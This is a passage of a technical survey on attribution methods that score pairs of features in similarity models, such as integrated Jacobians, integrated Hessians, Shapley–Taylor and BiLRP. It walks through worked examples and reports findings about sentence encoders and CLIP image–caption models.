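Deep layers need fewer steps because less of the network lies between them and the embedding, so the derivatives vary less along the line. If a sentence encoder averages the last layer's token vectors, the embedding is a linear function of those vectors. In that case, if the score is a dot product, one step gives the exact result.

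### Attributing to a hidden layer

Most studies attribute scores to a hidden layer to reduce these computing requirements. The calculation first runs the actual input and the reference input up to the chosen layer. It then interpolates between the two resulting sets of vectors and runs only the remaining layers. The backward passes also stop at the chosen layer, so each one takes less computation.

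Moeller and colleagues do this with a hook, a small function that replaces a layer's output while the network runs, so they don't have to change the model's code. For CLIP, they use 50 steps and the second-to-last hidden layer of both encoders.

The entries add up to the same mixed difference at every layer, because the line still begins at the vectors for the reference and ends at those for the actual input. The sum check therefore gives no reason to prefer one layer to another. The tables can still differ a lot between layers. In one of the 2023 examples, the word "poorly" lowers the similarity at layers seven and eleven, but its negative contribution is absent at the output layer, probably because the vectors of the other tokens have absorbed its effect by then.

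Such mixing makes the row and column labels less reliable. As an extreme example, suppose the encoder is e(x) = 2x₁, where x₁ and x₂ stand for two tokens, and we compare (1, 5) with itself, using references of zero. The score is 4, and the matrix at the input is [[4, 0], [0, 0]] because x₂ has no effect.

Now suppose the network computes 2x₁ by copying x₁ into both positions of a hidden layer, giving (x₁, x₁), and then adding the two. Attributing the score to that layer gives the matrix [[1, 1], [1, 1]]. Three quarters of the credit is now in a row or column labelled with the second token, although that token never influenced the score. The dummy axiom still holds for the hidden vectors, but not for the tokens used to label them.

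Another network could compute the same function with the hidden layer (2x₁, 0), and its matrix would be [[4, 0], [0, 0]]. Implementation invariance fails because the hidden layer is part of the implementation. Only a narrower form holds, for networks that have the same vectors at the chosen layer and compute the same function from there on.

The path also changes, because the hidden vectors now move in a straight line, whereas in conductance they follow a curve. Some points on this line may be combinations of vectors that do not occur together for any text. Attributions to the input have a similar problem, since a vector halfway between a word and a padding token does not correspond to any token.

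In their survey, Opitz and colleagues say attribution has an advantage over methods that match last-layer vectors because it can reach earlier representations, whereas those methods compare tokens already mixed with their context. This advantage is smaller when attribution stops at layer nine of twelve, as it did in the 2024 study of sentence encoders. Möller and colleagues leave the relation between layers and context to future work.

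Forward-mode differentiation could make shallow layers more practical. For two texts of 12 tokens, 2,500 integration points would take 60,000 passes, fewer than the 76,800 that full Jacobians need for 50 points. However, each pass would run through more of the network. Shallow layers might also need a more accurate integration rule, since S-MPNet's had not converged at 2,500 equally spaced points.

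## Other methods that score pairs of features

Integrated Jacobians are one of several ways to score pairs of features. Some of the alternatives work on any network and others only on dual encoders, and they can give different scores even for a single product of two features.

### Applying integrated gradients twice

Integrated Hessians score pairs of features within one input. The attribution that integrated gradients gives to feature i, IGᵢ(x), changes when the input changes, so it is itself a function of the input. Janizek and colleagues therefore apply integrated gradients to IGᵢ. The result, Γᵢⱼ, is the part of feature i's attribution that feature j accounts for. For two different features,

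Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − rᵢ)(xⱼ − rⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (r + αβ(x − r)) dα dβ.

The name comes from the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives. The entry Γᵢᵢ, which pairs a feature with itself, has an extra term containing the first derivative, because the factor xᵢ − rᵢ in IGᵢ also depends on xᵢ.

The simplest case is F = xy with a reference of 0 for both features. Integrated gradients divides such a product equally, so each feature receives xy/2. Applying the method again to the function xy/2 splits it into two halves of xy/4. The full matrix is

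[[xy/4, xy/4], [xy/4, xy/4]].

The two-input method treats x as one input and y as the other. The mixed difference is xy − 0 − 0 + 0 = xy. The mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere, so its average over all combinations of α and β is also 1. The single entry of the attribution matrix is therefore x × y × 1 = xy.

The factor of ¼ comes from the path. In integrated Hessians, both features are always the same fraction αβ of the way to their actual values, so every derivative is taken on one diagonal line. As x and y grow together along this line, each accounts for half the growth in their product, and applying integrated gradients a second time halves each share again. In the two-input method, x and y move independently and cover the whole rectangle between the references and the actual values. Its integral therefore lacks the factor αβ, which averages ¼.

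The two methods also account for different totals. The entries of integrated Hessians add up to the whole change in output, so some of them must include the effects of single features, which the mixed difference subtracts beforehand. But integrated Hessians do not separate these effects from interactions. For example, the function xy is zero whenever y is zero, so x has no effect alone, but the entry for x with itself is xy/4.

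The division also depends on the exponents. For x³y, the two entries that pair x with y together receive ⅜ of the value, while the entry that pairs x with itself receives 9/16. The two-input method assigns all of x³y to the pair of x and y.

### Replacing ReLUs with a smooth function

The formula for Γᵢⱼ needs second derivatives, so for ReLU networks Janizek and colleagues rely on the softplus replacement described earlier,

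softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^(sz)) / s,

where a larger sharpness s gives a closer match to the ReLU.

Take the earlier example ReLU(x + y − 1), with actual values of 1 and references of 0. The output rises by 1. If we apply the formula directly, each feature paired with itself receives 0.15 and the cross entries receive 0, so the total is only 0.31. With softplus, the matrix approaches

[[0.33, 0.17], [0.17, 0.33]]

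as s grows, and these entries add up to 1. Carrying out the two applications of integrated gradients one after the other gives the same matrix for the original ReLU. The definition therefore works for this function, and the error enters only when the formula moves a derivative inside the integral, which requires smoothness.

A sharper softplus stays closer to the original network but needs more computation. For a network with one layer, Janizek and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of integration points that grows with s², so making the curve ten times sharper raises the bound a hundredfold. In their experiments, they generally needed fewer than 300 points and often about 50.

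### Axioms and experiments for integrated Hessians

Integrated Hessians inherit most of their properties from integrated gradients. Besides completeness, they satisfy linearity, implementation invariance and a form of symmetry preservation, and for smooth networks Γᵢⱼ = Γⱼᵢ. Row i of the matrix adds up to feature i's integrated gradients attribution, so if the feature interacts with no other, Γᵢᵢ equals its whole attribution.

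Janizek and colleagues tested the method on simulated data where they knew the interactions. They trained networks on sums of ten terms, one for each pair of five features, and compared the scores with the true terms for each input. The figures are rank correlations:

| Method | Products of two features | Minimum or maximum of two features |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 0.991 | 0.313 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.992 | 0.271 |
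| Second derivatives at the input only | 0.008 | −0.086 |

The first column shows how much integration matters, but every method does poorly in the second. This may be partly because of what was counted as the right answer, since a term such as max(x₁, x₂) also contains effects of each feature alone.

Integrated Hessians matched the Shapley interaction index, an older method from game theory, with less computation. The researchers estimated that for 1,000 inputs with 500 features each, even approximating the index with 200 samples would take 1,000 hours. Integrated Hessians were slower than other methods when there were few features, but scaled better because graphics processors compute second derivatives in parallel.

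The researchers also compared two classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". A transformer correctly rated it positive and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler network, trained from scratch, rated it negative and had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "not".

Some interactions are harder to interpret. In "a bad, terrible, awful movie", the negative adjectives interact positively with one another. Each adjective after the first lowers the transformer's output less than it would alone, because the output is already close to its most negative value.

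Another test used 12,362 measurements of how leukaemia cells responded to pairs of drugs. The network had learned a strong negative interaction between venetoclax and artemisinin, and separate data confirmed that the two drugs have a weaker combined effect than their individual effects suggest.

### Interaction methods as rules for dividing joint effects

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn attribute the differences between such methods to how each one divides joint effects. They start by separating the effects of single features from the joint effects of groups, as in the account that supports the mixed difference.

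A method that reports only single features and pairs has no entry for the joint effect of three or more features, so it needs a rule for dividing that effect among smaller groups:

- **The Shapley–Taylor index** of order 2 leaves single effects and the joint effects of pairs intact. It divides the joint effect of a larger group equally among all the pairs in it, so each pair in x₁²x₂x₃ receives a third.
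- **Integrated Hessians** divide each product of powers in proportion to the products of the exponents. They divide even the joint effect of two features, assigning part of it to the features alone.
- **Augmented integrated Hessians**, a correction by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, leave single effects and the joint effects of pairs intact. They apply the rule of integrated Hessians only to larger groups.
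- **Sum of Powers**, also by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, divides larger groups only among pairs, in proportion to the sum of each pair's exponents. In x₁²x₂x₃, the two pairs that contain x₁ receive ⅜ each and the remaining pair receives ¼.

Integrated Jacobians also fit this scheme. They discard every effect that involves only one of the two inputs. They divide the remaining effects among cross pairs, which contain one feature from each input, by applying the monomial rule to each input separately.

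The earlier Siamese example makes the rules comparable. Its score of 8 consists of x₁²y₁² and x₁x₂y₁y₂, each worth 4. If we join the two inputs into one vector for the methods that require it and add the two entries for each pair, the division is as follows:

| Method | a₁ with b₁ | Each other cross pair | Each pair within one input | All single features together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 5 | 1 | None | None |
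| Integrated Hessians | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Augmented integrated Hessians | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 4.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

Every row totals 8. Integrated Hessians assign only half of this total to cross pairs, although both terms of the score are zero unless both inputs are present. The other half goes to pairs within one input. These scores are not errors, because the encoder multiplies x₁ by x₂, and they measure how features of one text combine before the comparison. Integrated Jacobians show more directly which word in one text matched which word in the other.

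Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest methods like Shapley–Taylor for finding strong interactions between groups of a chosen size, and methods like integrated Hessians for an overview of groups up to that size.

### Computing the Shapley–Taylor index

The Shapley–Taylor index switches features between their reference and actual values, as the Shapley value does, and needs no derivatives. Let T be a set of features already at their actual values, with all the others at their references. The interaction of i and j in that situation is

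F(T, i, j) − F(T, i) − F(T, j) + F(T),

where the brackets list the features at their actual values. This is the mixed difference for two features. The index averages it over all orders of switching the features, and T contains the features that come before both i and j. For F = xy there is only the empty set, so the pair receives all of xy, as in the two-input method.

Exact computation is difficult because there are so many sets of features. Two texts with 10 and 12 tokens have 22 features and about 4.2 million sets. Janizek and colleagues note that exact computation is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general algorithm is known.

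With a dual encoder, the index can be computed exactly for short texts, because each embedding depends only on the tokens of its own text. The 10 tokens have 1,024 subsets and the 12 tokens have 4,096, so computing all the embeddings takes 5,120 encoder runs, and only dot products remain. An image with about 200 patches has far too many subsets to encode them all, so the index has to be estimated by sampling.

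### BiLRP

BiLRP keeps the structure of integrated Jacobians but replaces the integral with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, run LRP separately for each number in the embedding of each input. This divides every embedding number among the input features. The credit for a pair is then

Rᵢⱼ = Σₖ Rᵢₖ Rⱼₖ,

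where Rᵢₖ is the share of embedding number k that belongs to feature i of one input, and Rⱼₖ is the corresponding share for feature j of the other. Integrated Jacobians use the same sum of products, with shares from integrated gradients.

The LRP rule in BiLRP has a setting, γ. The rule multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ, then divides each unit's amount among the units that feed it in proportion to their contributions. Suppose a unit computes 3x₁ − x₂, which equals 2 at (1, 1). With γ = 0, the shares are 3 and −1. With γ = 1, the contributions become 6 and −1, and scaling them to add up to 2 gives shares of 2.4 and −0.4. A larger γ therefore shrinks negative shares. Eberle and colleagues use it because gradients in deep networks become noisy and produce negative entries that do not correspond to anything in the inputs.

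BiLRP needs no integration points, so it takes two backward passes for each number in the embedding. For an embedding of 768 numbers, this is 1,536 passes per pair, compared with 76,800 for integrated Jacobians with 50 points. The image network VGG-16 requires more passes because its last feature layer has 8,192 numbers for a picture of 128 by 128 pixels. Eberle and colleagues projected these onto 100 random directions, which reduced the total to 200 passes. The same projection would also reduce the computation needed for integrated Jacobians.

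BiLRP loses implementation invariance in exchange. Consider two encoders for non-negative inputs:

e(x) = x₁ and e(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂)).

Both always output x₁. If we compare (1, 1) with itself, the score is 1, and integrated Jacobians with references of zero give [[1, 0], [0, 0]] for both. BiLRP with γ = 1 gives the same matrix for the simple encoder. In the longer one, it no longer lets the two occurrences of x₂ cancel, so the features' shares of the embedding are ⅔ and ⅓, and the matrix is

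[[4/9, 2/9], [2/9, 1/9]].

More than half of the credit now goes to entries involving x₂, which has no effect on the score. The entries still add up to 1, so checking the total would not reveal the problem. Eberle and colleagues prove that BiLRP preserves the total in ReLU networks without biases, which are constants that units add.

With γ = 0, BiLRP reduces to Hessian × Product, which multiplies each mixed second derivative at the actual inputs by the two feature values. In a ReLU network without biases, this gives the same scores as integrated Jacobians with references of zero. Scaling the input to such a network by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, so the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input, and its average equals the gradient at the input.

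### How well BiLRP performs

Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a network trained to count matching digits in two six-digit sequences. Hessian × Product found the matches but added some spurious negative scores, and BiLRP with γ = 0.09 removed most of these. The researchers treat the matches as the correct explanation because the network computes the same function as a program that counts them. This assumes implementation invariance, which BiLRP itself does not guarantee. The result therefore shows only that a well-chosen γ suited this network, and the same setting may not suit another.

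The researchers also applied the method to faces. With VGG-16's last feature layer, the similarity of two faces depended on small areas such as the eyes or nose, while an earlier layer matched broader regions. They suspected that the last layer had discarded information needed to recognise people, and tested this by training classifiers on each layer. On one dataset, accuracy was 19% with the last layer and 62% with the earlier one.

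They also compared scanned astronomical tables from early printed textbooks. BiLRP showed that their purpose-built network matched pairs of digits, while VGG-16 relied partly on the tables' borders. They drew this conclusion from one pair of tables, which is enough to reveal a fault in VGG-16 but not to show how reliable the purpose-built network is.

In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) adapted BiLRP to transformers. They trained a model to compare sentences by their nouns alone, so they knew which pairs of words should receive credit. The average cosine similarity between the explanation and the correct pairs was 0.81 for BiLRP, 0.62 for Hessian × Product and 0.67 for a comparison of token embeddings.

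### Three methods for dual encoders

**Interaction-CAM** is the special case of integrated Jacobians with one integration point, N = 1, and references of zero. Its entries are

aᵢ × Σₖ (∂gₖ/∂aᵢ × ∂hₖ/∂bⱼ) × bⱼ,

with both derivatives taken at the actual inputs. This is Hessian × Product for two encoders that may differ. Moeller and colleagues call N = 1 the worst possible approximation to the integral. This is too strong for ReLU encoders without biases, where one point is exact. But the method fails where an encoder is saturated, just as gradient times input does. If the encoder is the earlier one-ReLU network, comparing 2 with itself gives a score of 1, of which Interaction-CAM assigns nothing and integrated Jacobians assign everything.

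**InteractionLIME** fits a simpler model to the dual encoder's behaviour near one pair of inputs. It extends LIME, a widely used method that does this for a single input. The program hides random sets of tokens and image patches and records the resulting scores. It then fits a table of weights W and a constant c so that

score ≈ c + the sum of Wᵢⱼ over all pairs whose token and patch are both visible.

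The method fits a bilinear model to samples with some patches and tokens hidden, and uses the model's weights as the explanation. Moeller and colleagues reimplemented it with 1,000 samples, replacing hidden patches with the image's average colour and hidden tokens with padding. Samples that resembled the original inputs counted more in the fit. The method needs no access to the network's internals, but they found the results sensitive to the settings of the fitting procedure.

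One reason may be that there are more weights than samples. A caption of 10 tokens and an image of 200 patches have 2,000 pairs, twice the number of samples. Many different tables of weights then fit the scores equally well, and the fitting procedure determines which one the user sees.

The model also has no terms for single features. Suppose there is one token and one patch, and the score is 1 when the token is visible and 0 when it is hidden, regardless of the patch. The token and patch don't interact, and the mixed difference is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0. But if all four combinations count equally, the best fit is c = ⅓ and W = ⅔, so the method reports a strong interaction.

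In 2025, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues also used hidden tokens and patches to compute weighted Banzhaf interactions for CLIP. Their method scores single tokens and patches as well as pairs, so in this example it can assign the whole effect to the token and none to the pair.

**Direct multiplication** applies CLIP's final projection to the vector of each token and patch, then computes the dot product for every pair. It needs only one run of each encoder and no derivatives.

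How accurately the dot products between token vectors explain a score depends on how the encoder builds its embedding. If a sentence encoder averages its token vectors and the score is the dot product of the two embeddings, the pairwise products divided by the number of pairs add up exactly to the score. These divided products also equal the integrated Jacobians for the last layer with references of zero. CLIP's transformers instead take each embedding from one special position, so the final vectors at other positions play no direct part in the score. The dot products of those vectors may resemble the model's comparison but are not guaranteed to.

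ColBERT, a search model, avoids this gap by computing its score from token comparisons. As Opitz and colleagues describe, it finds the best-matching document token for each query token and adds up the similarity scores of those matches. The matches therefore account for the score exactly, but this exact breakdown is available only for models built this way.

### More than one number per pair

All these methods give each pair one number, which can hide effects that cancel. If two features reinforce each other in some situations and duplicate each other in others, their average interaction could be close to zero. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) instead gives each pair three numbers, including one for synergy, where the features contribute more together than separately, and one for redundancy, where their contributions overlap.

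The paper applies this to 26 attention heads, components of a transformer that move information between tokens, in a circuit that determines which name completes a sentence. This produces three numbers for each of the 325 pairs of heads, plus one for each head alone. For one combination of head types, synergy exceeded redundancy by 0.43 on average, while for another redundancy exceeded synergy by 0.88. Both patterns matched what researchers already believed about these heads. For a caption and an image, the same approach would produce three maps per phrase instead of one, which would show more but take longer to read.

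The table compares the main methods, where h is the number of values in an embedding, N is the number of integration points, and n is the total number of features in the two inputs.

| Method | What the entries add up to | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | Mixed difference | Differentiable dual encoder, two reference inputs | 2hN backward passes with full Jacobians |
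| Integrated Hessians | Whole change in output, including entries for single features | Smooth network, reference input | Second derivatives, often at 50 to 300 points |
| Shapley–Taylor index | Whole change in output, including entries for single features | Any model, reference input | Scores for up to 2ⁿ sets of features |
| BiLRP | Score, for ReLU networks without biases | Dot-product model, propagation rules for each layer type | 2h backward passes |
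| Interaction-CAM | Score only in special cases, such as ReLU encoders without biases | Differentiable dual encoder | 2h backward passes |
| InteractionLIME | Fitted model's score minus its constant | Any two-input model, replacement values for hidden parts | About 1,000 runs of each encoder and a fit |
| Direct multiplication | Score only if embeddings are averages of token vectors, after dividing by the number of pairs | Token and patch vectors in a shared space | One run of each encoder |

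## Findings about sentence-similarity models

Möller and colleagues used integrated Jacobians to study what sentence encoders match when they compare two texts. Their main results in 2023 and 2024 come from S-MPNet and versions of it that they fine-tuned on the STS benchmark, so the results describe a small encoder of that time.

| Analysis | Texts | Layer | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration, parts of speech (2023) | STS test pairs | Not stated | Exact |
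| Share of negative entries (2023) | 1,000 STS test pairs | 11 and output | Exact |
| Syntactic roles (2024) | STS test pairs | Probably 9 | Exact and approximate |
| Negation (2024) | 87 sentences containing "not" | Probably 9 | Exact and approximate |
| Opposite adjectives (2024) | 23 adjective triplets | Probably 9 | Exact and approximate |
| Recurring words (2024) | 148,315 pairs of Quora questions | 8 | Exact and approximate |

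The approximate attributions explain the unmodified encoder, and the exact ones explain an adjusted version. The 2024 paper gives layer nine as its standard layer but does not state which layer was used for the three analyses marked "probably".

### How much of the score a few pairs explain

Möller and colleagues tested whether a few token pairs determine the score by adding up the entries of each attribution matrix in order of absolute size, largest first. On average, the top 5% of entries summed to 77% of the score. For texts of 10 and 12 tokens, the top 5% is 6 of the 120 entries.

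However, the standard deviation was 133 percentage points, and for some sentence pairs the top entries had a negative sum. Dissimilar sentences may account for part of this spread. If a pair's score is only 0.05 and its top entries add up to 0.2, those entries amount to 400% of the score.

The standard deviation fell below 5 points only when the sum included at least 78% of the entries, and below 2 points at 92%. The researchers conclude that the encoder has to attend to most tokens to make accurate predictions. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a short list of top pairs doesn't reliably account for the score. The researchers only left entries out of the sum, so they did not test how the encoder would score the texts without the minor words.

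### Nouns, verbs and matching roles

To analyse parts of speech, the 2023 study combined the token entries into entries for whole words and labelled each word with its part of speech. Nouns and verbs dominated the largest attributions. This result partly reflects how common each part of speech is, so a controlled test is a useful check.

In *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) studied sentence similarity without using attributions. They built sentences from a fixed vocabulary and grammar and compared their cosine similarities. Sharing the nouns that name the participants raised similarity more than sharing the predicate, long modifiers or additional phrases. This confirms the finding about nouns and suggests that verbs matter less.

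BiLRP produces similar results. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* applied it to a Sentence-BERT model on all 1,379 STS test pairs, and pairs of nouns received the most credit. Noun-verb pairs also ranked near the top, as did pairs of a noun and the end-of-text marker, though these pairs have no obvious meaning. In plain BERT with averaged token vectors, the two end-of-text markers formed the strongest pair. Fine-tuning on similarity greatly reduced this effect.

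In 2024, Möller and colleagues used a parser to label each word's grammatical function, then counted how often each pair of functions appeared among the top 10% of attributions. Pairs with the same function were the most common, and subjects paired with subjects ranked first at about 7%. The adjusted and unmodified encoders largely agreed on these pairs but differed on mixed ones. Subjects paired with predicates were the most common mixed pair in the unmodified encoder but ranked only 14th in the adjusted encoder.

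Nikolaev and Padó, by contrast, found that the exact roles of the participants were largely irrelevant to similarity. The two results are compatible because sentences about the same event often put the same noun in the same role, so an encoder that matched only nouns would also give high credit to pairs of subjects. Comparing "the dog chases the cat" with "the cat chases the dog" would separate the two explanations, since an encoder that matches words would pair "dog" with "dog" and one that matches roles would pair "dog" with "cat". The STS pairs were not designed to make this distinction, so the 2024 result is weak evidence that the encoder uses roles.

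### What a negative entry means

The number of negative entries depends on the layer as well as on the sentences. In the 2023 study, 38% of the entries at layer eleven were negative, but only about 5% at the output layer, although both sets of entries explain the same scores. A negative entry therefore does not necessarily indicate a contradiction, or a positive entry a match.

In some matrices, the positive entries exceed the highest possible total, so negative entries also have to offset them. Möller and colleagues suspect that the encoder overweights matching words and offsets this with negative values for unrelated pairs. They often found no clear negative entry for two words that did contradict each other.

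A two-word sentence compared with itself shows that negative entries can arise without any contradiction. Suppose the two words' shares of the embedding are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.2, −0.6). The embedding is their sum, (1, 0), and the cosine is 1. The attribution matrix is

[[1, −0.2], [−0.2, 0.4]].

The positive entries add up to 1.4, and the negative ones reduce the total to 1. The negative entries appear because the two words move the embedding in partly opposite directions.

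A negative entry alone therefore does not establish a mismatch in meaning. This limitation matters a great deal for negation, where the researchers expected a negative sign, and less for the finding about nouns, which relies on the largest positive entries.

### Negation and opposites

Möller and colleagues compared 87 sentences containing "not" from the STS test set with the same sentences without "not", and added up the credit that "not" received for each pair. The total was negative in only about 16% of cases for the unmodified encoder and 9% for the adjusted one. In 90% of cases, "not" accounted for less than 8% of the score in the unmodified encoder and less than 14% in the adjusted one. They took this as further evidence that sentence encoders mostly ignore negation.

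The signs of the attributions are weak evidence for that conclusion. Deleting "not" makes the two sentences identical and gives them the maximum cosine of 1, so including the word can never raise the score. Its attribution was still usually positive. One likely reason is that the calculation starts from a row of padding, and adding any ordinary word makes the padding more like a sentence. The percentages are not clearly small either, since an even split among ten tokens would give each 10%. Measuring how far the score falls below 1 when "not" is present would be more direct.

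The test with adjectives used sentences such as "This house is beautiful", paired once with a synonym ("pretty") and once with an opposite ("ugly"). Pairs of opposites generally received less credit than pairs of synonyms, but the credit was rarely negative. The comparison between the two is more informative because it does not depend on the sign, and it suggests that the encoder distinguishes opposites from synonyms to some extent. But the set is small and uneven in quality. It lists "erroneous" as the opposite of "thorough", and four pairs of opposites, such as "small" and "big", appear twice, once in each order.

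Tests that don't use attributions give stronger evidence about how models handle negation. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, with one query for each document. A model passes only if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Random ranking passes 25% of the time. A model that ignored the negation would fail because it would rank the same document first for both queries.

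| Model | How it compares texts | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 (S-MPNet) | Dual encoder | 8.1% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Dual encoder | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | Dual encoder | 39.0% |
| jina-reranker-v2-base-multilingual | Reads query and document together | 65.2% |
| o3-mini | Language model that orders the documents | 77.3% |

The result for S-MPNet confirms that this encoder handles negation badly. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the same encoder scores "Global warming is real" as more similar to "Global warming is a hoax" (0.81) than to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78).

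Further training can reduce the problem. Truong and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder on 248,000 examples that contrast negated sentences with merely cautious ones. The two similarities changed to 0.39 and 0.85, and the pass rate on the document test rose from 8.1% to 40.6%. The weakness is therefore not inherent to dual encoders. However, the encoder's average score on general search tasks fell from 43.1 to 35.8.

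*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) shows that the choice of test sentences can exaggerate how poorly encoders detect negation. Negating a sentence usually changes one or two words, while a paraphrase may replace nearly all of them. An encoder that is sensitive to wording will then rate the negation as more similar to the original than the paraphrase is, even if it also detects the change in meaning.

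Frias tested nine configurations of newer encoders on two tasks and measured the probability that a pair with the same meaning scores higher than a pair with opposite meanings. This probability was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 comparisons when the opposites shared many words and the paraphrases shared few. When both kinds of pair had the same word overlap, the two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. The test set contained only 80 pairs, so these figures are imprecise.

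The 87 sentence pairs in the 2024 study have the same imbalance, because each pair differs by a single word. The document test is less prone to it, because the two competing documents have nearly the same wording.

### Words that score highly wherever they recur

To study the effect of individual words, Möller and colleagues looked at Quora questions in which the same word appeared in both texts. They averaged the credit for each word that occurred at least 30 times. The table shows some of the results, with standard deviations:

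| Encoder | Word | Average credit |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Auckland | 0.737 ± 0.045 |
| Unmodified | Cambodia | 0.713 ± 0.098 |
| Unmodified | the | 0.007 ± 0.007 |
| Adjusted | 2500 | 0.399 ± 0.169 |
| Adjusted | anger | 0.236 ± 0.096 |
| Adjusted | 30 | 0.212 ± 0.178 |
| Adjusted | very | 0.003 ± 0.005 |

The sizes of the entries are not directly comparable between the encoders, because the unmodified encoder's entries add up to about the score plus 1. The rankings are similar, with a correlation of 0.81, but numbers rank much higher in the adjusted encoder.

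The researchers conclude that some words always receive high credit with little variation. This is true of "Auckland", but for "30" the variation in credit is almost as large as the average. A word's average credit also depends on the questions it appears in, so it does not isolate the effect of the word.

In a small test that supports the main finding, the researchers inserted the same place name into two unrelated sentences and varied the name. One sentence was about the birth of a puppy and the other about the number of hurricanes per year. The unmodified encoder gave the sentences a similarity above 0.3 when both named Auckland, Cambodia or Granville, but only 0.19 for Europe and 0.13 for the USA. So a shared place name can raise the similarity of unrelated texts by very different amounts. The paper reports only these five names for this pair of sentences, so the test does not show how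 common the effect is.

### Other languages and newer encoders

The BiLRP study also examined a multilingual version of BERT that had not been fine-tuned for similarity. Its rank correlation with human ratings was between 0.47 and 0.59 when both sentences were in the same language (English, German, Russian or Chinese), but only between 0.25 and 0.36 when the languages differed. Matching nouns and matching verbs received less credit in English–German pairs than in English pairs, which suggests that the model had trouble connecting words with their translations. Opitz and colleagues recommend more work of this kind because they regard many aspects of meaning as common to all languages.

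Two studies from 2026 use different methods to explain newer encoders. *Is Reasoning Always Useful?* (2026) examines models that write out reasoning before embedding a query, which can include an image. It holds the candidate answer fixed and uses single-input integrated gradients to attribute the similarity to each word of the reasoning. It then subtracts the word's attribution for a similar but wrong candidate, which shows whether the word helps distinguish the two candidates. To check the result, the researchers replace the highest-ranked tokens with padding and recompute the query's embedding.

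*Xetrieval* (2026) cites the 2023 method as an earlier way to explain search results, but it breaks embeddings down into sparse features instead. These features are recurring patterns that people can often describe in words, and only a few are active in any one text. They can identify a topic that two texts share even when no single pair of words expresses it.

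## Findings about image–caption models

CLIP models are trained to match whole captions with whole images, with no labels linking words to parts of an image. Moeller and colleagues used integrated Jacobians to find out whether the models learn these links anyway.

They examined OpenAI's original models and several open versions trained on other collections of web images and captions, such as LAION. As described earlier, they attributed scores to the second-to-last hidden layer and used 50 integration steps. The test pairs came from three datasets:

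- **Coco** supplied about 3,500 pairs of photographs and captions, with boxes that people had drawn around the objects.
- **Flickr30k** supplied about 8,000 pairs of the same kind.
- **HNC**, short for Hard Negative Captions, supplied 500 pairs. Its captions follow a simple template of subject, predicate and object.

The researchers used only objects that appeared once in the image and had a box larger than one patch.

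### From the attribution matrix to a heatmap

Most of the experiments use ViT-B/16, which cuts an image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A caption of 10 tokens therefore produces 1,960 entries, too many to read as a table. To make a heatmap, the user selects some words, adds up their rows, and lays the result over the image.

A made-up example with three words and four patches shows the procedure:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
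|---|---|---|---|---|
| brown | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.01 |
| dog | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| grass | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The heatmap for "brown dog" is the sum of the first two rows: 0.04, 0.15, 0.01 and −0.03. Selecting patch 2 instead gives a map over the caption, with 0.05 for "brown", 0.10 for "dog" and −0.02 for "grass". Adding all three rows gives patch totals of 0.03, 0.13, 0.07 and 0.02, which don't show which word each patch matched.

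### The pointing test

In the pointing test, the researchers computed a heatmap for each object name in a caption and checked whether the patch with the most credit lay inside that object's box. They also measured how much of the positive credit fell inside the box. If the dog in the example occupies patch 2, the heatmap passes the test, and 75% of the positive credit (0.15 of 0.20) is inside the box.

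The table shows the results on COCO, in percent. Direct multiplication compares token and patch vectors without using derivatives, and the researchers tried it at two layers.

| Method | Top patch in box, OpenAI model | Median credit in box, OpenAI model | Top patch in box, fine-tuned LAION model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 79.0 | 72.3 | 83.2 |
| Interaction-CAM | 54.6 | 38.6 | 58.4 |
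| Direct multiplication, hidden layer | 38.1 | 29.8 | 34.6 |
| InteractionLIME | 34.9 | 27.9 | 37.8 |
| Direct multiplication, final layer | 21.4 | 18.1 | 30.3 |

A randomly chosen patch sometimes lands in a box, especially a large one, but all the methods were scored on the same boxes, so box size can't explain the differences between their scores. The comparison with Interaction-CAM is especially informative because that method is integrated Jacobians with a single integration point and references of zero. For the OpenAI model, the full method scored 24 points higher than Interaction-CAM.

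The OpenAI model's score was lower on the other two datasets, at 72.1% on Flickr30k and 65.0% on HNC.

### Removing patches and words

Moeller and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests. They ranked the patches with the caption left whole, then the tokens with the image left whole. The table gives the area under the curve of similarity scores for the LAION model after fine-tuning on Coco:

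| Method | Patch deletion (lower is better) | Patch insertion (higher is better) | Token deletion (lower is better) | Token insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 65.94 | 113.35 | 4.32 | 9.26 |
| InteractionLIME | 83.43 | 86.48 | 4.05 | 9.89 |
| Random order | 85.04 | 85.18 | 7.52 | 7.47 |
| Direct multiplication, hidden layer | 88.88 | 87.53 | 7.41 | 6.72 |
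| Interaction-CAM | 91.39 | 80.21 | 7.86 | 7.77 |
| Direct multiplication, final layer | 101.35 | 69.01 | 6.28 | 7.82 |

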